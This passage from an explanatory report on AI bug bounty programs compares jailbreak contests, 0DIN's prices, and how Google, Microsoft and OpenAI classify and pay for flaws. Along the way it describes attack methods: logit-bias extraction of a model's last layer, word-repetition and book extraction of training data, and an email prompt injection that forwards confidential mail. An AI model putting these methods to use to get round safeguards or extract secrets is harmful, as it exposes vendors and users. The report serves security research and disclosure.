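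OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) was stricter than Anthropic's program in one way. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique, which leaves some room for judgment about how much the wording may change. OpenAI required a single prompt that would get all ten questions answered from a new chat without triggering its moderation system. It offered $25,000 to the first person to do this and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts, recognising that attackers aren't limited to one. It could also choose to pay smaller awards for partial success.

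By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had cut the challenge from ten questions to five and limited it to Codex Desktop, an app for its coding tool. The top prize was still $25,000, but the rules no longer listed a fixed prize for using several prompts. Five questions are easier to clear than ten if they are equally hard. A prompt with an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, would clear all ten about 11% of the time and all five about 33% of the time. But the questions may have been harder, and real successes aren't independent, since a prompt that works on one question is more likely to work on the next.

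OpenAI (2026) made this contest permanent on 9 July 2026 and doubled the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.6 and for the last weeks of testing on GPT-5.5. The confidentiality agreement for the earlier contests covered all findings, so the public would learn of a winner only if OpenAI announced one.

There is little public sign of a later change. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, but Help Net Security mentions no new amount for jailbreaks. OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and outside testers' work. The July announcement covers GPT-5.6 "and going forward", but OpenAI tells participants about scope changes directly, so outsiders can't be sure whether Astra is included.

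### What does it mean when nobody wins?

A contest that nobody wins is some evidence that a safeguard is hard to beat. The participants had relevant skills, knew exactly what they had to do and would have earned money if they succeeded. If they couldn't get past the classifiers in 3,000 hours, someone with a casual interest in weapons is unlikely to do so in a few hours.

A trial that finds no universal jailbreak is only weak evidence that none exists. Anthropic's first trial, which tested a prototype, found none in about 3,000 hours. Its later public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If people found universal jailbreaks at random at the public challenge's rate, a 3,000-hour trial would still find none about 44% of the time (e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 0.44). This calculation is rough because the two trials had different safeguards, questions and participants,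 but the first trial's result alone gives little reason to think the prototype was stronger than the version that people broke.

All four successes in the public challenge came on the sixth and seventh days. If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it would have reported no winner, even though the classifiers were just as vulnerable. People learn from failed attempts, so their chances may be much better in the last hour of a contest than in the first.

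A contest also doesn't attract every attacker. A government laboratory has no use for $15,000, and a criminal who finds a universal jailbreak may prefer to keep it. The result also applies only to the subject of the questions and to the model and classifiers tested. It provides almost no evidence about narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic's improved classifiers let through 4.4% of the machine-generated prompts, and none of those prompts needed to be a universal jailbreak to succeed.

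Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but that someone would probably find one eventually. It said perfect resistance is probably impossible for any vendor at present, so it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce and to detect them quickly. A contest can test fairly well how hard they are to produce. A standing program has the further advantage of being open when someone invents a new technique.

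### Selling a jailbreak to someone else

A researcher whose jailbreak works on several companies' models, but who isn't in any of their private programs, can offer it to 0DIN, a Mozilla program that buys flaws in models made by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others. Under terms updated on 2 October 2026, 0DIN pays up to $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe.

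0DIN's *Program Scope* gave these prices for flaws in models as of June 2026. The severities come from the October terms.

| Flaw | Listed price | Starting severity |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of a model's weights and layers | $15,000 | Severe |
| Content manipulation (predictably planting harmful or misleading data) | $5,000 | High |
| Interpreter jailbreak (running code outside the model's permitted environment) | $2,500 | Medium |
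| Guardrail jailbreak (getting restricted content) | $500–$1,000 | Low to high |
| Extraction of a prompt | $100 | Low |

0DIN's terms and price list don't quite agree. A high-severity guardrail jailbreak could earn up to $5,000 under the terms, but the price list's maximum is $1,000. The terms also set the lowest reward at $500, which conflicts with the $100 for a prompt. Researchers can send a short outline before deciding whether to submit the details, and 0DIN promises to reply within three business days with a decision on scope and a likely price range.

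0DIN also buys application flaws that begin with a prompt injection and lead to an unauthorised action. Severity starts at low to medium for reading data, medium to high for changing data, and high to severe for running commands.

A jailbreak qualifies only if it is unpublished and affects the latest generation of a commonly used model. The June list excluded jailbreaks about illicit substances for both Anthropic's Claude models and xAI's Grok, and also excluded those about copyright violations for Grok.

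The duplicate rule is more generous than Google's "first reporter wins". The first researcher to report a low-severity jailbreak worth $500 receives the full amount, the second receives $250 and the third $100. Later reporters only get credit. For more serious flaws, researchers who report the same flaw within seven days of the first report split the reward. Somebody still has to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same, but a wrong decision costs a researcher less when the second report also earns something.

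After agreeing a price with a researcher, 0DIN contacts the model's vendor, which can ask for the full report. 0DIN can't repair the model itself, so its reason for buying jailbreaks is different from a vendor's. It publishes a scoring framework for jailbreaks and offers defenders a scanner and a feed of current threats. According to CyberSecTools, a directory of security products, it turns validated reports into tests for these services. A company that has built a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model can use such tests to check whether a known jailbreak works on the chatbot, then add a filter or restrict what it does.

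This weakens the argument that a jailbreak has no value unless the vendor can fix it permanently, because a report can help defenders recognise an attack while the model remains vulnerable. 0DIN still pays far less than the private contests. At the June prices, a researcher who sold it a universal biological jailbreak as an ordinary guardrail bypass would earn at most $1,000, compared with up to $35,000 from Anthropic or $50,000 from OpenAI if she had been accepted into their programs.

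Independent contests also pay for jailbreaks. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, October 2026) reported that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. That is a pool for many entrants, whereas the amounts from Anthropic and OpenAI are for a single finding.

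## Do leaked prompts, training data and model weights qualify?

Large vendors may reward a researcher who extracts a model's weights, sensitive training records or another user's input, if the information is genuine and confidential. A leaked system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) usually earns nothing unless it contains something sensitive. Some of these rules protect only the vendor's property, not customers or the public.

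### What someone can extract by asking questions

Suppose the invoicing service trains its assistant on customers' old invoices. An attacker who can only send questions and read the answers might attempt any of the following:

- membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, such as a certain law firm's March invoice
- attribute inference, which means filling in an unknown part of a training record, such as the amount when he already knows the firm and the date
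- training data reconstruction, which means reproducing a record, such as the full text of that invoice
- property inference, which means learning a fact about the training data as a whole, such as how many customers pay late
- model extraction, which means recovering the model's weights or building a working copy, for example by training another model on its answers

Someone might also try to get the system prompt, another customer's questions, or the model's hidden reasoning, which is text that some models write before answering and that the vendor doesn't show.

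Membership inference can reveal private information even though the attacker must already have the record in question. For example, if a debt collector trains a model only on its debtors' files, anyone who confirms that a person's file was in the training data learns that the person was in debt.

### Severity follows the data

Microsoft rates leaks of prompts, training data and model weights by how confidential the extracted information is. These ratings apply only when an attacker infers the information through the model. If someone downloads the weights from a misconfigured storage account, Microsoft applies its ordinary rules for information disclosure.

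| What the attacker does | Confidential or highly confidential data | General data | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Critical | Important | Low |
| Extraction of another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Attribute inference | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Membership inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
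| System prompt extraction | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability | Not a vulnerability |

Of these leaks, Microsoft rates only model theft Critical. A stolen model mainly harms Microsoft, while a reconstructed training record may harm the person it describes. Google's rewards suggest the opposite priority, since its October 2025 program pays up to $5,000 for model theft and $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

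Microsoft's severity ratings also depend on which category a triager chooses. A flaw that lets an attacker read another user's confidential input by asking a crafted question is rated Important. A flaw that exposes the same text through a zero-click prompt injection is rated Critical, although the victim does nothing in either case.

These leaks qualify only if the attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", which Microsoft doesn't quantify. This requirement is hard to meet with membership inference. Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 invoices, of which 100 were in the training data. Her method correctly flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,900. That makes 90 correct flags and 990 incorrect ones, so a flagged invoice has only about an 8% chance of having been in the training data, even though the method is right 90% of the time.

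### Does a working copy count as theft?

Under its 2023 criteria, Google accepted reports of model theft only if the researcher extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Microsoft defines model theft more broadly and gives the example of an attacker using a model's answers to build a functionally equivalent copy.

*Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes a cheap way to imitate embedding models sold by OpenAI and Cohere. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The researchers collected the commercial models' outputs and trained a small model to produce similar ones. They estimated that the outputs cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere, and that stealing a model this way costs less than $300.

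Google's 2023 criteria would exclude this imitation because it doesn't contain the original weights. Microsoft might accept it if it behaves enough like the original. Google's exclusion is easy to defend, since the attacker pays for answers like any other customer and the vendor may have no particular bug to fix. But a competitor who wants a cheap substitute may not care whether its weights match the original's.

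SecurityWeek's description of the October 2025 category as theft of a model's parameters suggests that an imitation still wouldn't qualify.

### How researchers extracted a layer of OpenAI's models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered weights from the last layer of commercial models through their public interface. This layer converts a model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

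The internal state contains far fewer numbers than the list of scores. In the LLaMA models, for example, it has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the list has 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. This limits the scores a model can produce. Suppose the internal state has only two numbers and there are five tokens. Every list of five scores is then a mixture of the same two fixed lists. After collecting two different lists of scores, an attacker can reproduce all later ones by combining them, and can infer from this that the internal state has two numbers.

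In matrix form, the collected scores are Q = WH, where W is the last layer and H holds the internal states. The rank of Q, which is the number of independent lists of scores in it, can't exceed h, the length of the internal state. The researchers therefore sent random prompts until new lists stopped raising the rank. In a test on Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the rank stopped at 2,048, the correct value of h. They also used the same data to recover WG, the last layer multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G.

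OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers make chosen tokens more likely by adding a bias to them. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside a fixed reference token. They then subtracted the bias to find how far each token's original score was from the reference, and repeated this for other tokens.

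Extracting the last layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For one version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers spent $200 to find the length of the internal state and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost up to $2,000. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting anything and deleted the data afterward. OpenAI confirmed the lengths but asked them not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo.

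OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested was to stop customers from using the bias and seeing log probabilities in the same request, because having both made the attack ten times cheaper. Bounty programs want specific remedies like this, though this one removes a combination of features that some customers may use. Another team found the same flaw at about the same time, so a program that pays only the first reporter would have paid only one of the two teams.

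The finding fits Microsoft's definition of model theft, which includes inferring a model's architecture or weights. It is less clear how Google would have applied its 2023 criteria, because Google didn't specify how much of a model a researcher had to extract. The researchers found the exact length of the internal state, which is part of the architecture, but proved that nobody can recover the exact last layer with this kind of access.

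A Critical rating would probably overstate the danger. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. The result matters more as proof that an outsider can extract some exact weights from a commercial model.

### Training data that is already public

Models also reveal text they memorized in training. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes produced other text, a small share of which was copied from its training data. For $200, the researchers obtained more than 10,000 different memorized passages, including personal contact details and a bitcoin address. They reported the attack to OpenAI in August 2023 and published after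 90 days. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tested.

Newer models had other weaknesses. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* varied widely:

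| Model | Share of the book extracted | Altered prompts needed to start |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The altered prompts came from a simple jailbreak that randomly changed letters and word order until one version worked. These results are among the strongest, since most of the experiments on the 11 copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. The researchers notified all four vendors on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app, but when the 90 days ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

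Neither finding fits the reward rules well. Google's 2023 criteria covered training data only if it was sensitive and non-public, and excluded copyright problems. Microsoft rates the reconstruction of public data as Low. A report that a model reproduces a published novel is therefore weak, even though the novel's author may object strongly and the vendor may face legal consequences. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that memorized text can infringe copyright both in a model's output and in its weights.

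Personal details are harder to classify. A phone number on an old web page is technically public, but its owner may not expect a chatbot to give it to strangers. Vendors that exclude all public information avoid judging such cases, but they also ignore some harm to privacy.

Google's criteria also gave "membership inference" as another name for training data extraction, although they are different attacks. The criteria listed only reconstruction as in scope, so a researcher who could confirm that a record was in the training data, but not reconstruct it, would not have known whether to report it.

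### Is a system prompt a secret?

Microsoft doesn't treat extracting a system prompt, by any method, as a vulnerability. Google's 2023 criteria accepted a leaked prompt only if it contained sensitive information. Piao and colleagues found that four vendors added exclusions to their policies in 2023, such as for prompt extraction and off-topic chatbot answers.

A program may list a price for leaked prompts without paying for them. 0DIN, for example, marked its $100 price as not applicable for every model on its June 2026 list. The sample reward table in HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies that run such programs, has higher rewards. A High severity leak, such as one that exposes "hidden system prompts or sensitive request headers", is worth $5,000, while a prompt leak that reveals only non-sensitive information is rated Low and worth $500. A company that copies the table still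 has to decide which prompts are sensitive.

The argument for paying for leaked prompts is that they can help an attacker. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the nonprofit's list of AI security risks, warns that a prompt may contain passwords, name the type of database behind a tool, or describe which users have special permissions. An attacker who reads a rule against running code knows to try bypassing that rule next. F5's *Module 7*, a training page from a security vendor, compares the leak to disclosing sensitive source code.

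OWASP concludes that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. Someone who talks to an assistant for long enough can work out most of its rules without seeing the prompt's exact wording. One of OWASP's examples is a bank whose prompt states a daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker gains little by reading the limit if the bank's payment server enforces it. But if the limit exists only in the prompt, the flaw is that a customer can persuade the assistant to transfer more, whether or not anyone has seen the prompt.

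For this reason, a program can reasonably decline to pay for the prompt alone, but it should still consider what the prompt contains. Developers shouldn't store database passwords in prompts, but if a leaked prompt contains a working one, an attacker can use it until someone changes it. Under a literal reading of Microsoft's rule, this leak isn't a vulnerability, though Microsoft would presumably want to know about the password. A researcher should therefore report the exposed password or the missing check on payments, and mention the prompt only to explain how she found it.

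A prompt can also have commercial value, because a developer may spend months refining one that a competitor could copy in seconds. Vendors could accept reports that protect this value, as they do for weights. They probably treat the two differently because weights are far more expensive to replace and an outsider can't work them out from a few conversations.

OpenAI takes this commercial approach in its safety program, which covers hidden reasoning and other proprietary information. OpenAI doesn't explain why it singles out reasoning, but a competitor could use the hidden text to train a model that imitates OpenAI's. Proprietary information might also include a confidential system prompt, although OpenAI doesn't mention prompts.

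### How to show that a secret is real

A model may output a made-up system prompt instead of its real one. In December 2024, Microsoft excluded reports of hallucinations in which a model "supposedly" leaks its prompt, so a convincing screenshot is not enough to qualify.

To check whether a leaked prompt is real, a researcher can repeat the extraction in new chats with differently worded requests. If the prompt's wording keeps changing, the model is probably making it up. Consistent wording is a good sign but not proof, because a model can repeat the same invention. She can then test whether the assistant follows the prompt's instructions. For example, if it tells the assistant never to discuss refunds over $200, she can ask about refunds of $190 and $210 in a new chat and see whether the answers differ.

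If the vendor lets customers write their own system prompts for the same model, a researcher can put a long random string in one and try to extract it. Recovering the string shows that her technique can retrieve real prompts, because the model couldn't have guessed it. This doesn't prove that she extracted the vendor's own prompt correctly.

The same idea works well for testing whether a model leaks another user's input. The researcher types a random 12-digit number into one of her two accounts and tries to retrieve it from the other. A random guess has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching it, and the test doesn't expose anyone else's data.

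To check for training data in ChatGPT's output, Nasr and colleagues searched for that output in nine terabytes of text from several public web collections. They counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched. In news articles written after the collections were made, they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that number to set the threshold. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8% contained information they could find in the collections.

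The rest weren't necessarily invented, because the collections didn't include all of ChatGPT's training data. When the researchers manually searched Google for passages from 494 outputs, they found memorized text in nearly twice as many outputs as the automatic search had. So while a match is strong evidence that a passage is real, failing to find one is only weak evidence that it was invented.

A researcher can most easily prove that a training record is real by finding it on the web, but that also shows the record is public, so the report would fail under Google's 2023 criteria. If the record is private, the researcher usually can't check it, but the vendor can search its own training data. The researcher can make that search easier by reporting exact text with unusual details, such as an account number, instead of a summary.

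Confirming a leak of weights or hidden reasoning also depends on the vendor's help. Carlini and colleagues tested their method for extracting weights on open models with known dimensions before OpenAI confirmed the results for its own models. Hidden reasoning is harder to test this way because a model can write plausible reasoning whenever someone asks for it. If the vendor has kept the original reasoning, it can compare that with the researcher's copy, so the researcher should save the exact output and the time of the conversation.

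## How is a flaw's severity turned into a payout?

A vendor rates a flaw's severity, looks up a base reward in a table, and then adjusts it for factors such as the quality of the report. Severity alone doesn't determine the reward. Anthropic, for example, scored the flaw in its code review tool at 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100 for it. The category the triager chooses often affects the reward more than any bonus does, and can make it several times larger or smaller.

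### Scoring a prompt injection with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In version 3.1, which many companies still use, a scorer answers eight questions. Seven of the answers correspond to numbers, and the other, about whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, determines which formula combines them.

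In the invoice attack, hidden text makes a customer's assistant send her address book to a fraudulent supplier. A triager might score it like this:

| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker strike from? | Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need first? | An ordinary supplier account | 0.62 |
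| Does anyone else have to act? | Yes, the customer asks for a summary | 0.62 |
| How much confidential data is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much can the attacker alter? | Low (one email goes out in her name) | 0.22 |
| Does anything stop working? | No | 0 |

The three kinds of damage combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0) = 0.657. If the damage stays within the component that has the flaw, the impact is 6.42 × 0.657 = 4.22. The ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 2.07. Impact and ease of attack add up to 6.29, which CVSS rounds up to 6.3. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 count as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 or higher as Critical.

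Another triager could answer some of the questions differently:

| Triager's view | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| An address book is only a minor loss of data | 4.6 | Medium |
| The answers above | 6.3 | Medium |
| Asking for a summary is normal use, so nobody else has to act | 7.1 | High |
| The damage also spreads from the assistant to the customer's mail | 8.5 | High |
| The attacker also needs no account to send an invoice | 9.3 | Critical |

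Each of the last three rows keeps the changes from the row before. The final score equals EchoLeak's, although the attack is the same one that scored 6.3. Most of these disagreements would also come up with ordinary software, but they are more common with an assistant. Because it reads on the user's behalf and works across several systems, it is harder to say who acted and where the damage occurred.

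CVSS also has no good way to score an attack that works only sometimes. Version 3.1 has two levels of attack complexity, and choosing the higher one lowers the invoice attack's score from 6.3 to 5.4. A triager who chose it because the attack is unreliable would get the same score whether the attack works 60% of the time or 2%.

Version 4.0, published in November 2023, deals better with user interaction. It separates passive interaction, where the victim uses the system normally, from active interaction, where the victim has to do something specific, such as dismiss a warning. Asking an assistant for a summary would probably be passive. The calendar attacks on Gemini showed the need for a similar test, based on whether the victim has to do anything unusual.

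No version of CVSS suits jailbreaks. Under CVSS 3.1, an attack scores 0 if it causes no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A technique that extracts detailed instructions for a biological weapon would therefore score 0, unless the triager argued that getting past the filter is a loss of integrity. This is why Anthropic had to write a new scale for cyber jailbreaks.

### Rating by type of flaw, or by type of agent

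Bugcrowd's Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy lists types of flaw and gives many of them a default priority from P1 (most critical) to P5. This is quick, and two triagers who agree on the type will start from the same rating. Bugcrowd rated prompt injection P1 when it first added AI entries in late 2023, and has since revised those entries.

A single default severity rating is a poor fit for prompt injection because the harm varies so much. A client that followed the default would give P1, the highest rating, both to EchoLeak, which could expose private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, and to hidden text that only changes the style of an invoice summary.

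Under its older security rules, OpenAI took the initial priority for most findings from Bugcrowd's taxonomy, but could change both the priority and the reward based on likelihood or impact. It promised a detailed explanation to researchers whose reports it downgraded. P5 findings earned neither money nor points.

OWASP, the nonprofit that also lists AI security risks, has proposed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System for agents. A 2025 draft averages a flaw's CVSS score with a score out of ten for the agent itself, then adjusts the result slightly for how mature the exploit is. The agent's score covers ten features, including autonomy, tool use, memory and unpredictable behaviour, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1 point.

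Averaging a flaw's CVSS score with a score for the product's features can understate serious flaws and overstate minor ones. Suppose a fairly simple assistant scores 4 for its features and has a flaw that CVSS rates 9.3. The average is 6.65, so the flaw drops from Critical to Medium on the CVSS bands, although the attacker steals just as much data. A minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2 in a highly autonomous agent that scores 9 would average 5.5. The feature score describes the product, so it is the same for two very different flaws in the same agent. It helps show how dangerous an agent could be, but a bounty program needs to know how much the reported flaw adds to that danger. The tool use and autonomy that matter in a particular attack should already be part of its CVSS impact.

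### Google prices the result and the product

Google used to estimate how likely and how harmful an attack was. Under the abuse rules that covered its AI products until October 2025, Google paid these amounts:

| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70–$5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70–$5,000 | $1,337 | $100–$500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100–$500 | Credit only |

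The odd amounts are a joke based on 1337, which resembles "leet", hacker slang for "elite". The impact rating reflected the harm an attack could cause, such as privacy violations or financial loss, and how many users were at risk. The probability depended on what the attacker needed beforehand, such as the victim's ID or access to their device, and on whether the victim was likely to notice.

A researcher could not easily predict her reward from this table. If the panel lowered either rating from high to medium, the maximum fell from $13,337 to $5,000. She also had to guess how Google counted the users at risk.

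The October 2025 program replaced these two estimates with the result of the attack and the importance of the product. SecurityWeek gives the main amounts:

| Product tier | Examples | Change to a victim's account or data | Theft of sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Google Search, Gemini Apps, core Workspace apps | Up to $20,000 | Up to $15,000 |
| Standard | AI Studio, Jules, other Workspace apps | Up to $15,000 | Up to $15,000 |
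| Other | AI features elsewhere in Google's products | Up to $10,000 | Up to $10,000 |

Less serious attacks earn much less. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 each for phishing, model theft and context manipulation, which is lasting interference with the victim's AI environment. VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* gives the lowest amount as $100, for denying service to other users of a standard product.

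A researcher can now look up the likely maximum payout before she starts testing. She also has a reason to keep going after a partial success. If an injection into a flagship product only lets her plant a convincing phishing page, she can earn up to $5,000. If she extends it to steal sensitive data, she can earn up to $15,000.

Google then multiplies the base reward for report quality and novelty. Together, these multipliers can raise the maximum reward by 50%, from $20,000 to $30,000. Google uses the same multipliers in its other reward programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

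Google's *Bonus Awards Rules* also describe a percentage bonus, added for a limited time to rewards for reports about products that Google names in advance. A 50% bonus adds $500 to a $1,000 reward. Since September 2023, these bonuses have also applied to abuse reports, which included AI reports at the time.

### Microsoft prices the severity and the report

Microsoft listed the following rewards for Copilot and Bing's generative search in December 2024, a month after raising them:

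| Report quality | Critical flaw | Important flaw | Moderate or Low flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $30,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Medium | $20,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Low | $12,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

In February 2025 Microsoft announced that it would also pay up to $5,000 for Moderate flaws in Copilot. It could already choose to pay more than the amounts listed in its 2024 table.

Microsoft's program divides flaws into three types: inference manipulation (such as prompt injection), model manipulation (such as poisoning the training data) and inferential information disclosure (such as extracting training records). Once Microsoft has decided on a flaw's severity, it pays the same amount for all three types.

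In Microsoft's table, a high-quality report earns two and a half times as much as a low-quality one for a Critical flaw, and three times as much for an Important flaw. A low-quality report of a Critical flaw earns $12,000, the same as a high-quality report of an Important one. Microsoft wants reports that let its engineers quickly reproduce, understand and fix the problem, and the higher payouts give researchers a strong reason to write them.

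A payout doesn't reliably show how dangerous a flaw is. Someone who knows only that Microsoft paid $12,000 for a flaw can't tell whether it let attackers steal data without the victim clicking anything.

If a flaw falls under more than one Microsoft program, for example because it affects both Copilot and a Microsoft 365 online service, the researcher gets only the highest single reward. Microsoft normally gives the bounty to the first person to report a flaw, but it may also pay the difference to a later reporter who adds new information.

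Meta starts from a maximum payout and deducts from it. Piao and colleagues quote two of its reasons for deductions: "limited internal access" and assets that are "intentionally scrapable", meaning that Meta allows automated programs to collect them. For example, a chatbot that reveals another user's public profile mostly exposes information the attacker could have collected anyway.

### OpenAI has two price lists

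OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion. To earn the maximum, a researcher needs a consistently reproducible, high-severity issue and the required remedy, according to SecurityWeek.

The Security Bug Bounty pays far more. OpenAI has raised its rewards in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Before March 2025 | Usual range of $200 to $6,500, maximum of $20,000 |
| March 2025 | Maximum for exceptional critical findings raised to $100,000 |
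| November 2026 | Base of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, and up to $172,000 in total for exceptional findings with bonuses |

In 2025 OpenAI also tested a temporary bonus for insecure direct object references, an old type of web access control flaw that isn't unique to AI systems. Changing a digit to open another customer's invoice, as in the earlier example, exploits this kind of flaw. Until 30 April, the bonus doubled the usual payout range to between $400 and $13,000, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*.

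The November 2026 increase raised payouts most for medium, high and critical flaws. Help Net Security reports that the midpoints of their payout ranges more than quadrupled on average. The maximum base payout for exceptional findings stayed at $100,000. The core products include ChatGPT, Codex and the API Platform, which developers use to build on OpenAI's models.

Three multipliers can raise the base. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report. It also describes an example that adds the top loyalty level, named "31337", and reaches $171,925. The loyalty multiplier must then be 1.15, because:

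$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Because OpenAI multiplies the bonuses, the total is higher than the $160,000 that adding 30%, 15% and 15% would give.

The same multipliers explain another of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. That is almost eight times the old amount and matches a $30,000 base with all three bonuses, which comes to $51,577.50. A new researcher who reports the flaw in an old feature could get only the quality bonus, for a total of up to $34,500, about five times the old amount.

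The loyalty bonus depends on the researcher's level, not on the flaw. For the same finding, a researcher at the top level would earn up to $39,675, which is $5,175 more than the newcomer. OpenAI presumably wants to keep experienced researchers from moving to another program. The bonus for recent features is more clearly linked to security, because fewer people have tested those features.

OpenAI applied the new amounts to reports awaiting a reward and offered to make up the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days. This helps researchers who would otherwise have regretted reporting a flaw promptly, but it excludes those awarded bounties earlier. Researchers at the startup Hacktron said on 18 September that they had reached OpenAI employees' accounts and its internal code, and they received $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*. That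 was more than six weeks before the announcement, so the back payment would not have covered them.

### One flaw under three programs

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in an email can make an assistant forward confidential messages to an attacker. The victim only has to ask for a summary of her mail. The attack works in 14 of 20 attempts, and no one has reported it before.

To compare the rewards, assume the same flaw exists in a flagship Google product, in a Microsoft Copilot product covered by the AI bounty, and in ChatGPT. The researcher writes an excellent report with a reliable demonstration and recommends a confirmation step. She is new to each program, and the affected feature isn't new.

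**Google's** base reward is up to $15,000 because the main result is theft of sensitive data from a flagship product. If the full 50% bonus for quality and novelty is available in this category, the maximum is $15,000 × 1.5 = $22,500. An ordinary variation on a known attack would probably get no novelty bonus, so its reward would be lower.

The attacker steals another user's data, and Microsoft's severity rating depends on whether it treats the request for a summary as normal use or as user interaction. If it is normal use, the flaw is Critical, and a high-quality report earns $30,000 under the December 2024 table. If it is user interaction, the flaw is Important and earns $12,000. EchoLeak makes the Critical rating more likely.

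The report fits **OpenAI's** Safety program because the attack exceeds the 50% success rate required for a hijacked agent and the report includes a remedy. The maximum reward there is $7,500. OpenAI may move the report to its Security program because the attacker also gains access to private data. If OpenAI then rated the flaw critical, the reward would be up to $30,000 × 1.15 = $34,500.

| Program | How the vendor classifies the flaw | Highest reward under these assumptions |
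|---|---|---|
| Google AI | Theft of sensitive data, flagship product | $22,500 |
| Microsoft AI | Critical | $30,000 |
| Microsoft AI | Important | $12,000 |
| OpenAI Safety | Hijacked agent | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Security | Critical flaw in a core product | $34,500 |

These figures show how much the maximum payout depends on classification. It changes by a factor of 4.6 depending on which program OpenAI assigns a flaw to, whereas OpenAI's quality bonus adds 15%. At Microsoft, it changes by a factor of 2.5 depending on whether the flaw is rated Critical or Important. A researcher therefore has more to gain from proving exactly what the attacker can steal, and how little the victim has to do, than from polishing the report. The figures don't show which company is most generous, because they come from different dates and Google and OpenAI promise only "up to" these amounts.

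If the attack worked in only 8 of 20 attempts, OpenAI would no longer count it as agent hijacking, but Google and Microsoft don't publish a minimum success rate.

The difference between OpenAI's two prices is hard to justify by harm alone, because the victim loses the same messages whichever program covers the flaw. OpenAI may think that hijacked agents are easier to find than conventional security flaws, or harder to fix completely, though it hasn't said so. It does pay well for some failures of model behaviour, including up to $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak.

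### Do vendors price AI flaws differently?

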